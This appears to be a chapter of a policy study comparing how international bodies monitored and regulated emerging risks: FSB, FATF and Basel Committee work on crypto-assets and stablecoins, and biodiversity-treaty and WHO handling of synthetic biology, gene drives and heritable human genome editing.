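Financial authorities began following cryptocurrencies mostly by collecting statistics, whereas members of IMO plan to learn about autonomous ships from the people who run them. A cryptocurrency, such as bitcoin, is a digital token that people hold and transfer on a distributed ledger, usually with no bank or government backing it. Officials use the broader term *crypto-assets*, which includes *stablecoins*, tokens whose issuers try to keep the price steady, for example at one US dollar.

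The total market value of crypto-assets rose from under $20 billion at the start of 2017 to more than $800 billion in January 2018. That March, finance ministers and central bank governors from the G20, a group of large economies, discussed crypto-assets in Buenos Aires. They promised to apply the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and looked forward to its review of those standards. They asked the other financial standard-setters to keep monitoring crypto-assets and to consider joint responses if necessary.

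### What the FSB decided to measure

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities and standard-setters, had the main monitoring job. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, along with international bodies such as the Basel Committee. Its decisions are not legally binding.

According to the FSB's *Crypto-assets* (2018), members agreed early that year that crypto-assets posed no material risk to global financial stability "at this time", but they wanted "vigilant monitoring" because the market was changing fast and the data were poor. In March, the FSB's chair, Mark Carney, told the G20 that even at their peak, crypto-assets were worth less than 1% of world output. A committee on financial vulnerabilities and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central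 banks, then chose indicators for monitoring the market. The FSB approved the list in June and published it in July.

The indicators follow the routes by which a crash in crypto-assets could harm the rest of the financial system.

| Channel | How trouble could spread | What the FSB would follow | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Holders who lose money spend less | Total value and growth, prices, volatility, sales of new coins, flows to and from ordinary currencies | Public data, compiled by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) |
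| Confidence | A crash or fraud makes people distrust other parts of finance | Members' impressions of the market | Regular calls and meetings |
| Exposures | Banks and other firms lose money on crypto-assets or related contracts | Trading in crypto derivatives, and banks' own holdings | Clearing houses' disclosures, and the Basel Committee |
| Payments | A failure interrupts payments that people rely on | Wider use in payments and settlement | CPMI members |

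The FSB also compared the volatility of the main cryptocurrencies with that of gold, currencies and shares, and checked whether their prices moved together. If crypto prices started to move with share prices, a fall in one market might add to losses in the other.

The FSB preferred indicators that were easy to obtain and compute, and comparable between countries and over time. These criteria favoured prices and market values, which anybody could download. The FSB knew much less about leverage (investing with borrowed money) and banks' holdings, although it considered both important for judging whether losses would spread. The Basel Committee was still carrying out its first survey of banks' exposures, and the FSB would add the results when they became available. The FSB had only its members' impressions to gauge confidence.

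The FSB warned that traders might be manipulating cryptocurrency prices and volumes, for example by buying and selling the same asset among themselves to make a market look busy. The official figures for market size, then and later, may therefore be distorted.

### No level that required action

None of the indicators had a preset level at which the FSB would have to act. The closest the FSB came to setting one was to identify extra metrics that would take longer to develop, which it thought might be useful if its concerns increased. It gave no numerical threshold for adding these metrics, and adding them would only have extended its monitoring.

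Financial regulators do sometimes link an indicator to a response. Under the Basel Committee's countercyclical buffer, banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. The committee's guide compares the ratio of credit to national output with its long-run trend. The suggested buffer starts when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and reaches its maximum at 10 points. National authorities can depart from the guide, but they must publish the figure and explain their decision.

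The FSB understandably did not do this for crypto-assets, because it had no past crypto crisis from which to work out a dangerous level, and speculators could have moved the data. But it could have based a simple trigger on Carney's comparison. If members had agreed to start drafting recommendations once the market passed 1% of world output, they would have started in the first days of January 2021, when the market reached around $850 billion. The FSB's recommendations on stablecoins took about 16 months from the G20's request to the final text, so at the same pace it would have finished a general framework in May 2022. It actually finished in July 2023, 14 months later.

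That would have been too late to help the investors who lost money in the collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD, also in May 2022, because governments would still have had to write the recommendations into law. Market size is also an awkward trigger, since it falls when harm occurs. After the exchange FTX failed that November, the market was worth about $800 billion, again less than 1% of world output. A rule would have to require that drafting continue once it starts, whatever happens to the market.

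### Money laundering rules came first

FATF acted without waiting for the market to reach any particular size. It published definitions and guidance on virtual currencies in 2014 and 2015, after American police closed Silk Road, an online drug market where customers paid in bitcoin. In October 2018 it amended its standards to explicitly cover crypto-assets and the companies that trade or hold them for customers. In June 2019 it added detailed requirements for countries to license or register these companies, supervise them, and make them check their customers and report suspicious transactions.

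The most demanding part is the "travel rule", which FATF borrowed from its standard on bank transfers. When a customer sends crypto-assets worth more than $1,000 or €1,000, the company making the transfer must give the receiving company information about the sender and the recipient.

Crime involving crypto-assets was already visible, and fighting financial crime was FATF's main job. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked computers around the world and demanded payment in bitcoin, and in January 2018 thieves took about $530 million in tokens from the Japanese exchange Coincheck. Criminals can launder money through a small market as well as a large one, so FATF did not need to forecast how big crypto-assets would become. It could also extend its existing rules for banks. This was a familiar danger in a new setting, which regulators have generally handled better than unfamiliar dangers.

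Countries were slow to apply the new standard. In April 2025, nearly six years after issuing the detailed rules, FATF counted 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed as largely compliant or better. Meanwhile, the travel rule works poorly because a company that must send customer information may be dealing with one in a country that does not require companies to receive it. Large thefts also continued, including about $1.5 billion that hackers linked to North Korea took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Early standards gave FATF a way to measure countries' progress, but by themselves they were not enough to make countries comply or to stop large thefts.

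### Libra

Facebook announced Libra on 18 June 2019, three days before FATF published its detailed rules. Libra was to be a stablecoin backed by a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. An association of companies whose early members included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal would run it. Facebook could offer it to more than two billion users.

The FSB's market indicators could not have registered Libra, which existed only as a plan. Crypto-assets were worth just under $300 billion in total at the time, far below their peak, and stablecoins made up perhaps $5 billion of that. Finance ministers were alarmed at how many people might start using a private currency within a few years. Such a currency could weaken central banks' control over money in smaller countries, and a run on its reserve could disturb the markets where the association had invested.

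The 2018 monitoring may still have been useful. CPMI's work plan already included tokens with underlying assets, which it called second-generation cryptocurrencies, so central banks already knew something about them. G7 ministers set up a working group, which said in October 2019 that no global stablecoin should start until its promoters had dealt with the legal and regulatory risks. The G20 also turned to the FSB, which consulted in April 2020 and published ten recommendations that October. These asked authorities to make sure they had the powers to regulate global stablecoins, to cooperate across borders, and to require clear governance and redemption rights before a project began operating.

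Libra never launched. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left within four months of its announcement, the association scaled down the plan and renamed it Diem, and in January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate, a California bank. The threat of rules that no country had yet written seems to have contributed a great deal to its failure. Governments had an unusually good chance to stop Libra because its famous sponsor depended on their goodwill. They had no such leverage over stablecoins already in circulation, which grew from about $20 billion in October 2020 to more than $150 billion in early 2022.

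### Terra and FTX

TerraUSD was a stablecoin without a conventional reserve. A holder could exchange one unit for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which the system created on demand. This worked while people wanted Luna. When many holders tried to get out of TerraUSD at once in May 2022, the system issued more and more Luna, Luna's price fell, and each exchange required more of it. Both tokens became nearly worthless within about a week. American prosecutors later put investors' losses at more than $40 billion.

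FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its managers had let an affiliated trading firm use customers' money, and about $8 billion was missing. The administrators recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, though by then bitcoin was worth several times more.

| Date | What happened | Value of the whole market (approximate) |
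|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | First peak | Over $800 billion |
| July 2018 | FSB publishes its indicators | Under $300 billion |
| June 2019 | Libra plan and detailed FATF rules | Just under $300 billion |
| October 2020 | FSB recommendations on stablecoins | $350 billion |
| November 2021 | Second peak | $3 trillion |
| May 2022 | TerraUSD collapses | From $1.8 trillion to $1.3 trillion |
| November 2022 | FTX fails | From $1 trillion to $800 billion |
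| July 2023 | FSB publishes its full framework | $1.2 trillion |
| August 2025 | FSB gathers data for its peer review | $4 trillion |

The second peak of 2021 probably started the FSB's move from monitoring to general rules, and the failures of TerraUSD and FTX, which are the usual explanation for the move, made the rules stricter and harder to drop. In February 2022, before TerraUSD collapsed, the FSB had already warned that crypto-assets could come to threaten global financial stability. It published a draft framework on 11 October 2022, a month before FTX failed. In response to the failures, the final version of July 2023 had stronger recommendations on protecting customers' assets, conflicts of interest and cooperation between countries. Its revised stablecoin text also said that a global stablecoin should not depend on an algorithm for its value.

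Neither failure caused a general financial crisis, so the FSB's 2018 judgement about financial stability held up. The FSB had not tried to measure customers' losses, which were a matter for IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. In 2018 IOSCO's committee on markets listed custody, meaning who holds customers' assets and how, among the issues it might examine on crypto platforms. IOSCO published advice on custody in 2020, but did not issue full recommendations for crypto markets until November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed.

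The indicators also missed one way in which the trouble could reach banks. The FSB wanted to know the size of banks' crypto holdings, but Silvergate's problem was its reliance on deposits from crypto companies. These fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in the last three months of 2022 as customers withdrew their money after FTX collapsed. The bank announced in March 2023 that it would close.

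### A bank rule that was out of date before it applied

The Basel Committee began in 2018 by surveying banks' crypto-asset holdings and, separately, how its members treated them. Its rules did not mention crypto-assets, so banks could in principle apply the general requirements for "other assets". In March 2019 it issued a statement that banks dealing in crypto-assets should first investigate the risks, manage them properly, disclose their holdings and talk to their supervisors. It published a discussion paper that December, and drafts of a standard in June 2021 and June 2022.

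The committee adopted the standard in December 2022, five weeks after FTX failed, but had been working on it for three years. Banks still held few cryptoassets. In a survey the committee published that September, only 19 banks reported any, for a total of about €9.4 billion, or 0.14% of those banks' exposures. The committee could therefore write a severe rule without disrupting much existing business, which means that C in the two-period model was low.

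The standard divides crypto-assets into two groups. The first contains tokenised versions of ordinary assets, such as a bond recorded on a ledger, and stablecoins that pass certain tests. These get roughly the same capital treatment as the underlying asset. The second contains everything else, including bitcoin, and usually carries a risk weight of 1,250%. Because banks must hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a bank with $100 million of bitcoin needs $100 million of capital, compared with $8 million for assets at the ordinary 100% weight. Members also limited a bank's holdings in the second group, normally to 1% of its core capital and never more than 2%. This limit is a preset level with consequences, which the FSB's indicators lacked, but it applies to each bank rather than to the market.

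The committee expected to change the standard. Two Bank of Japan staff members and an official from Japan's financial regulator, who all took part in the negotiations, explain that it contained review clauses because the market was developing so quickly (関, 松野 and 中村 (2024), in *バーゼル委の暗号資産に係る基準改訂と新たな開示枠組みの概要*). The amendments of July 2024 specified what assets must back a stablecoin in the first group, which these officials say no international framework had done before.

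Members postponed the standard's start date by a year, from January 2025 to January 2026. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the disclosure templates would also start in January 2026, a year later than first indicated. Committee members discussed whether banks that issued their own stablecoins needed further rules and decided against it for the time being. According to the committee's release, reposted by Finextra, they considered the risks "broadly captured" by existing standards and would keep monitoring.

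Stablecoins then grew quickly, and in July 2025 the United States passed a law under which banks and other companies could issue them. This made the standard's treatment of "permissionless" ledgers, which anybody can help to run, very expensive for banks. The committee had placed assets on these ledgers in the second group because it thought some of the risks could not yet be controlled, and most large stablecoins use such ledgers. A bank holding $100 million of a stablecoin backed entirely by US Treasury bills could need $100 million of capital, but it would normally need none for the bills themselves.

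On 18 and 19 November 2025, six weeks before the standard was due to apply, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of it. The Financial Times reported that month that the United States and Britain had declined to apply the standard as written, and that the committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, thought the growth of stablecoins called for a different approach. Singapore had already postponed its version until at least 2027. Hong Kong went ahead in January 2026. The committee could do little about members that refused because its decisions have no legal force.

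The expedited review has moved slowly since then. In March 2026 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee endorsed the review, according to the BIS. In May the Basel Committee (2026) noted progress and promised an update later in the year. *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* (Alves, 2026) reports that members continued the review when they met in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September but announced no specific changes. Meanwhile, a group of pro-crypto senators has pressed American authorities over how they treat crypto on bank balance sheets, according to BanklessTimes' *Lummis Leads GOP Senators in Push for Fair US Bank Crypto Capital* (2026).

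For most of its life, the standard has worked like Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, which required special permission for cross-border drone flights. A very high capital charge kept most banks away from crypto-assets, so the committee could take its time. When banks wanted to enter the market, the restriction became more of a burden and pressure to change it grew. The early rule was still worth having if it kept banks out of the 2022 crash. Its weakness was that members had no quick way to revise it when conditions changed. It is hard to know how much the standard contributed, though, because banks had stayed away before it existed.

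### The 2025 peer review

By August 2025 the crypto market was worth about $4 trillion, roughly 15 times as much as when the FSB chose its indicators. The FSB still judged that risks to financial stability "appear limited at present", but it now had a framework and could check whether countries were applying it.

FSB (2025), a peer review of FSB members and other jurisdictions that volunteered, found "significant gaps and inconsistencies". It counted the jurisdictions at each stage, separately for crypto-assets in general and for stablecoins.

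| Stage of regulation, August 2025 | Crypto-assets | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial regulations | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed, not final | 4 | 4 |
| Framework final | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

These counts need careful reading. China and Saudi Arabia appear under "no framework" although they have acted by prohibiting crypto-asset activities. The United States appears only in the stablecoin column, among those with a proposed framework. Of the 11 jurisdictions with a final framework for crypto-assets, six are among the 18 FSB members in that column, and five (the Bahamas, Bermuda, Chile, Nigeria and Thailand) are among the ten volunteers from outside the FSB. Jurisdictions that volunteer for a review are probably keener than average to adopt a framework.

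A final framework could also differ considerably from the FSB's recommendations. Many countries did not fully cover borrowing, lending and margin trading, in which customers trade with borrowed money. Supervision and enforcement lagged behind the rules. Countries often lacked adequate requirements for stablecoin issuers' capital, risk management and winding up after failure. They also differed on how holders could redeem their coins and what the reserve had to contain, which matters when one company issues the same coin in several countries. Secrecy and privacy laws made it harder for authorities to exchange information. The reviewers assessed countries' progress but did not test whether the rules worked.

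Stablecoin rules were further behind, although the FSB had addressed stablecoins first. Five jurisdictions had final stablecoin rules nearly five years after its 2020 recommendations, compared with 11 that had final rules on crypto-assets about two years after its 2023 recommendations. The FSB says this is because existing laws were unlikely to cover the risks of stablecoins, so countries had to write new ones. That seems right, and it makes the date of an international text a less reliable guide to how quickly states adopt it.

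Some of the data the FSB had wanted in 2018 were still missing. The FSB recommended that countries improve their monitoring of links between crypto-assets and traditional markets, partly by requiring reports from companies. Regulators usually get such reports by licensing companies first, so authorities that delayed rules because the data were poor also delayed one of the best ways to improve the data.

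The risks had also changed. In 2018 the FSB worried mainly that a fall in crypto prices would hurt holders and exposed institutions. By 2025 stablecoin issuers held reserves of traditional assets comparable in size to the holdings of foreign governments or large money market funds. If many customers asked for their money at once, the issuers might have to sell those assets quickly and disrupt the markets for them. None of the 2018 indicators measured issuers' reserves, although the FSB had left room to add new ones.

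FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証 勧告の策定手順や文書標準化など6分野で改善提言* (2026) reports that the FSB has since examined its own methods. An October 2026 review of the G20's financial reforms in general found that the way the FSB drew up its recommendations, along with national legal systems, was an obstacle to applying them.

### Would early rules have made crypto respectable?

Some economists and politicians argue that regulators should stay away from crypto-assets because regulation would make them look safe. The American economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued this in the Financial Times a few days after FTX failed, under the headline "Let crypto burn". In May 2023 the British parliament's Treasury Committee warned of a "halo" effect if the government regulated retail trading in unbacked crypto-assets as a financial service, and wanted such trading treated as gambling instead.

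The crypto industry seems to value official recognition. When the CLARITY Act, a US bill on crypto markets, failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026, Compliance Week's *Banks entering crypto must close transaction monitoring gaps, experts say* (2026) called it a hit to the industry's "legitimization". The FSB attributed much of the market's growth in 2025 to a more permissive regulatory environment. FTX held licences in several countries and advertised them.

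The concern that rules would endorse a worthless product is a poor defence of monitoring in particular, because anyone who holds it should want to ban the product or leave it alone, whatever the indicators show. In its 2018 report, the FSB pointed to the absence of a material risk to global financial stability at the time, and did not use this argument. Rules also differ in how much respectability they confer. A 100% capital requirement does little to endorse bitcoin, and a duty to report suspicious transactions does not imply that customers' money is safe. The concern is most serious for licences that let companies sell to the public.

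Japan offers the best evidence of what such a licence can do. After thefts from two of its exchanges, Mt. Gox and Coincheck, it required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. The licence protected customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary, even if it also made FTX look safer in Japan. They could start withdrawing their money in February 2023, about three months after the bankruptcy, while most of FTX's other customers waited until 2025.

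Japan did this without waiting for the FSB, and any other country could have done the same, so the charge that monitoring replaced action applies more to national governments than to the FSB. In some places, however, national action was connected to the FSB's work. In July 2022 India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told parliament that a law to regulate or ban cryptocurrencies could work only with significant international collaboration. The FSB published its framework a year later, while India held the G20 presidency. In the October 2025 peer review, India was still among the six jurisdictions without a framework of their own.

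## How the biodiversity treaties screened synthetic biology case by case

Since 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have followed synthetic biology, in which scientists design or redesign living things with engineering methods, without writing binding rules for it. They had no figures to track like the prices and market value that the FSB could follow for crypto-assets. They asked groups of experts to look for new developments and judge them one at a time. The binding rules they had written for genetically modified organisms in 2000 turned out to cover much of the newer technology too.

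### The Cartagena Protocol

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large commercial scale in 1996, a year after the parties decided to negotiate a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when a group of crop-exporting countries including Canada, Argentina and the United States rejected the draft. Governments finished the text in Montreal in January 2000. By then the crops covered about 44 million hectares, less than a quarter of the area they reached in 2018. The Cartagena Protocol took effect in 2003.

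The protocol applies to "living modified organisms", meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material made through modern biotechnology. Before a company first ships modified seeds to a country for planting, that country must be notified. It then arranges a risk assessment and has 270 days to decide. It may refuse even if scientists are unsure whether the seeds would do harm, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. Exporters won lighter rules for grain meant for food or animal feed, which made up most of the trade.

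Like Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the protocol lets each country refuse something that arrives from abroad. Several of the largest exporters never joined it, including the United States, Canada and Argentina. The approval procedure also covers only organisms that somebody sends across the border on purpose. The protocol requires a country that releases a modified insect to take measures to keep it from flying across the border, and to notify its neighbours if it does, but gives the neighbours no veto.

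### Precaution without new rules

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research organisation, announced a bacterium controlled by a genome its scientists had built in the laboratory. That October in Nagoya, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to submit information on synthetic biology and, in the meantime, to apply precaution to the release of synthetic life. They have adopted a decision on the subject at every conference since.

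| Conference | What the parties decided | Who followed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nagoya, 2010 | Governments should send information, and be cautious about releases | The scientific committee |
| Hyderabad, 2012 | Governments should take a precautionary approach to threats of significant loss of biodiversity | The secretariat, through reports |
| Pyeongchang, 2014 | Governments should approve field trials only after risk assessments | A first expert group and an online forum |
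| Cancún, 2016 | The 2014 advice can also apply to some gene drives | The same group, with a longer mandate |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2018 | Regular horizon scanning is needed, and gene-drive releases should meet conditions | A renewed group, to propose how to scan |
| Montreal, 2022 | One round of scanning | A multidisciplinary expert group |
| Cali, 2024 | An action plan on skills and technology | A new group, to study benefits and impacts |

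None of these decisions binds a state in the way the protocol does. In the 2014 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties "urged" one another to act and only "invited" other governments to do so. According to the campaign organisation ETC Group, many diplomats went to the 2014 talks with instructions to get a complete moratorium on releases, but met stiff opposition from a small group of countries with strong biotechnology industries, particularly Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the UK. Because the parties decide by consensus, those five countries were enough to block a moratorium.

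The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity also had to decide whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue", the formal category for adding a subject to the scientific committee's work. They had agreed on seven criteria in 2008, including new evidence of significant and unexpected effects on biodiversity, and the urgency of the problem. In 2014 they concluded that they had too little information to finish the analysis. In 2018 they still wanted to complete it, but in 2022 they recorded that the results were inconclusive and dropped the question.

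The criteria were poorly suited to a technology whose products had mostly not left the laboratory. Nobody can show significant effects on wild nature before a release, yet the parties were asking governments to be careful about releases. The ripeness criterion can be similarly circular. The parties largely avoided this problem by working on synthetic biology anyway. In 2022 they added that this work should set no precedent for a permanent agenda item on synthetic biology or for permanent horizon scanning.

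The expert groups gave the parties a good reason not to hurry. The first group was asked whether the Cartagena Protocol already covered these organisms, and it concluded that the living organisms scientists were making, or were in the early stages of developing, were similar to living modified organisms as the protocol defines them. The drafters in 2000 had defined living modified organisms by the novelty of their genes and a broad class of techniques, so the protocol could cover methods nobody had invented yet. Products that contain nothing alive, such as a flavouring made by modified yeast, fall outside its core rules.

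### Gene drives and the 2018 conditions

A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. Scientists can attach machinery, usually based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that copies a genetic change onto the matching chromosome from the other parent, so that nearly all the offspring inherit the change. This is an engineered gene drive. In a simple model with random mating, perfect copying and no harm to the carriers, if a share *q* of gene copies carry the drive in one generation, the share in the next is

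1 − (1 − *q*)²

If 1% of copies carry the drive at the start, about 2% do after one generation, 28% after five and 92% after eight. An ordinary gene that gives no advantage would stay at about 1%. Eight generations of mosquitoes can take less than a year. Real drives don't match these figures exactly, because copying sometimes fails, some insects develop resistance to the drive, and the animals have to meet and mate. In a 2018 experiment at Imperial College London, a drive that made female malaria mosquitoes sterile spread through caged populations and wiped them out within about a dozen generations.

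By then campaigners were asking for a moratorium on gene drives in particular. In their 2018 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity instead called on governments to "only consider introducing organisms containing engineered gene drives into the environment" under three conditions, which also apply to experimental releases.

- Scientists have assessed the risks of that particular release.
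- Measures are in place to avoid or limit harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, those responsible have sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities whom the release might affect.

Researchers could go ahead if they met the conditions, while opponents had a text that treated release as an exception. The consent condition is the weakest, because "sought or obtained" can be met even if a community refuses, and the text leaves the condition's application to national law and circumstances.

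In the same decision, the parties agreed that "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessing" of new developments was needed. They did not set it up until December 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed their next conference by two years.

### How the scanning worked

The 2022 decision established one round of scanning between two conferences, and the parties created a multidisciplinary expert group to run it. At its July 2023 meeting, the group elected Kishma Primus-Ormond and Florian Rabitz as its chairs (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2023) and agreed on a two-track procedure. Members submitted topics they thought the parties should know about, and the secretariat reviewed the scientific literature. Both tracks started from a list of 54 trends and issues that the secretariat had revised from earlier expert work (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024).

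In October 2023 the group narrowed the field to 17 priorities and chose five for detailed assessment. It assessed those five at a five-day meeting in Montreal from 29 January to 2 February 2024. Third World Network, a campaign group that wants strict rules on biotechnology, lists them.

- **Gene drives** in living modified organisms.
- **"Self-spreading vaccines"**, live modified viruses that would pass from animal to animal in the wild.
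- **Self-limiting insects**, whose modification is meant to die out.
- **Artificial intelligence** and machine learning used together with synthetic biology.
- **Unequal participation** by developing countries in the field.

The experts chose self-spreading vaccines, an obscure idea that a delegate reading the news would probably have missed. They also chose unequal participation, a matter of money and politics that scanning cannot resolve. Because they ranked topics by judgement, with no numerical score comparable to the Basel Committee's credit ratio, a different group could reasonably have chosen five other topics.

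The group sent the scientific committee its assessments and recommendations, along with material for a review of how well the process had worked, according to another Convention on Biological Diversity paper. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol, meeting in Cali alongside the wider conference in 2024, noted the group's conclusions "where appropriate" in a decision on risk assessment recorded by the Convention on Biological Diversity. They also welcomed a separate expert group's voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, which is the closest thing to a new rule that the process has helped produce.

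### What the parties did with the advice

In Cali the parties acted on unequal participation by ordering a "thematic action plan" to help poorer countries with training, access to technology and shared knowledge, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's *Synthetic biology* (2026). They also set up a new expert group to identify the benefits of synthetic biology and its possible effects, good and bad. They did not explicitly continue the scanning, and Third World Network describes efforts during the talks to abolish it.

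The new group met for four days in May 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) describes a difficult meeting. Members disagreed on which applications counted as synthetic biology. They rejected an independent study commissioned to inform them because it had excluded journals based on their impact factor (a measure of how often others cite them) and surveyed too few people. They picked five priorities from a list of 12 areas of recent development but had time for only one, artificial intelligence and computational biology. They did not reach applications in conservation, microbiome engineering, artificial cells or the use of microbes to clean up waste.

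The experts advised the parties to consider a process for assessing new developments and to recognise the importance of horizon scanning. The scientific committee considered this advice in Nairobi that summer but could not agree. The draft decision it sent to the full conference, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), puts the paragraph on the value of scanning in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. One option for the next step would create another expert group, while the other states that a new group "is not necessary". Even the call for a precautionary approach is in brackets, although the parties had repeated it for sixteen years. Third World Network attributes the major differences that remained to a lack of time.

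The parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), includes synthetic biology in a list of scientific topics but does not give the decision's terms. Finance dominated the conference, and Carbon Brief's long guide to the key outcomes, *COP17* (2026), has no section on synthetic biology.

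The undisputed parts of the Nairobi draft were also modest. Under them, the secretariat would review everything the parties had done on synthetic biology since 2010 for gaps and duplication, and present the result before the nineteenth conference. The eighteenth is in Quito in 2028, so on the usual schedule the review would be ready in about 2030.

### Why some states wanted to stop watching

Some governments opposed the scanning from the start. At the 2022 conference, according to Third World Network, a few developed and developing countries backed an attempt to postpone the whole subject. Others objected that the technology was moving fast and that the parties had already discussed it for a decade. The chairs of the negotiating group advised that the conference had adopted its agenda and given them a mandate.

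There are reasonable arguments for ending the process. Each expert group costs money, which the parties have often promised only "subject to the availability of resources". Nobody has settled where synthetic biology ends and ordinary biotechnology begins, so the experts' remit has no clear limits. Countries that grow modified crops also have working regulators and the Cartagena Protocol, and may see a parallel process as duplication. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of BASF, a chemical company that also sells seeds, criticises restrictive readings of precaution under the treaty.

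Governments with biotechnology industries also have a less public reason to want scanning ended. Scanning produces lists of things that might need rules, and a named item is easier to put on an agenda than a general worry. Those who fear regulation can prevent it more easily by ending the scanning than by arguing about each result. ETC Group's *Protecting a Legacy of Precaution* (2022), a briefing for delegates, presents scanning as part of the convention's long practice of precaution, and opponents of scanning probably see it the same way.

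In 2018 the parties easily met the test for deliberate waiting because they had authority, they had considered rules, and a named group had to report back. By 2026 they were closer to deadlock, over whether to keep monitoring as well as over rules. That is a risk for any body that decides by consensus and has to renew its monitoring at every meeting, as the WTO did with its work programme on electronic commerce.

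### The moratorium and the conservationists' vote

The dispute over releases moved outside the treaty to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, state agencies, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. Its resolutions do not bind states, but conservation ministries and funders pay attention to them. In 2016 its members asked IUCN not to endorse gene-drive research, including field trials, until it had assessed the implications. In 2021 they instructed it to work on a general policy on synthetic biology.

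At the congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members adopted the policy, which calls for case-by-case decisions based on evidence and precaution and neither endorses nor rejects synthetic biology as a whole. They also voted on a separate motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. A motion needs a majority among governmental members and a majority among the other members. Most non-governmental members who voted supported the moratorium, but it failed by one vote among governmental members.

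Such a narrow result is weak evidence of what conservationists as a whole think. One advantage of a case-by-case policy was that people could support it while disagreeing about nearly every case. A moratorium would have required someone to define which organisms it covered and what evidence would end it. The supporters of the WTO's tariff standstill never settled those points for their own measure, and it lasted nearly 28 years.

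### Malaria and the release nobody can recall

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and the parasite to drugs. The Gene Drive Network (2024), which speaks for researchers and supporters of the technology, says gene drives might solve conservation and health problems that existing methods cannot. Mosquitoes would spread a drive themselves, so it would not depend on people buying nets or reaching a clinic. If a drive cut malaria deaths by a fifth, each year of delay after it was ready would mean about 120,000 more deaths.

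Supporters also argue that precaution can prevent researchers from gathering the evidence it requires. Cage experiments cannot show how a drive behaves across a savannah, so at some point a regulator must allow a small release to learn whether a large one would be safe, and a moratorium would prevent that. It might also drive away funders and trained staff, who do not easily come back. In 2018 an African Union panel recommended that the continent invest in the technology, which makes it hard to treat the dispute simply as one between rich and poor countries.

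Opponents reply that a release is the irreversible step. Nobody can recall a gene drive that is spreading through wild insects, whereas a government can withdraw a crop by telling farmers to stop planting it. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would bring its own uncertainties and would not undo damage already done. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so one country's approval may decide the matter for its neighbours. Option value counts against release here, as it counted against developing wild land in Arrow and Fisher's example.

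The two arguments are about different dates. Nobody is known to have released a gene-drive organism in the wild, and the 2018 conditions do not forbid laboratory work, so the treaty's caution has not yet held back a finished product. Target Malaria, a research project that develops drives, released modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019 and again in August 2025, but neither strain carried a drive. Days after the second release, the country's military government suspended the project, though no international text required it to. In *CBD SBSTTA-28*, an article for Target Malaria, O’Loughlin nevertheless treats the Nairobi talks as significant for the project. Regulators in countries with little experience may well rely on international wording.

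The disagreement may narrow as scientists develop drives that lose their ability to spread after some generations, and self-limiting insects of the kind the experts assessed in 2024. These give up some of the benefit because somebody has to keep releasing them, but Collingridge would have called them corrigible, since a mistake would fade by itself. The treaty parties' conditions do not distinguish between a drive designed to stop and one designed to spread across a continent, but a case-by-case assessment at least allows a regulator to do so.

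### Genome editing in humans

In the same week that the parties adopted their gene-drive conditions, governments faced a related choice about heritable genetic changes in humans. Saez (2018) reported from Sharm el-Sheikh on 29 November in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had just announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

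The World Health Organization (WHO) formed an expert committee within weeks. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two inventors of CRISPR editing, called in the journal *Nature* for countries to voluntarily adopt a fixed-term moratorium on pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. That July, WHO's director-general said regulators should not allow any such work until its implications had been properly considered. In July 2021 the committee published a governance framework, a guide to the institutions and values a country needs to oversee editing. Its recommendations included a global registry of trials and a way to report illegal or unethical research, but not a treaty.

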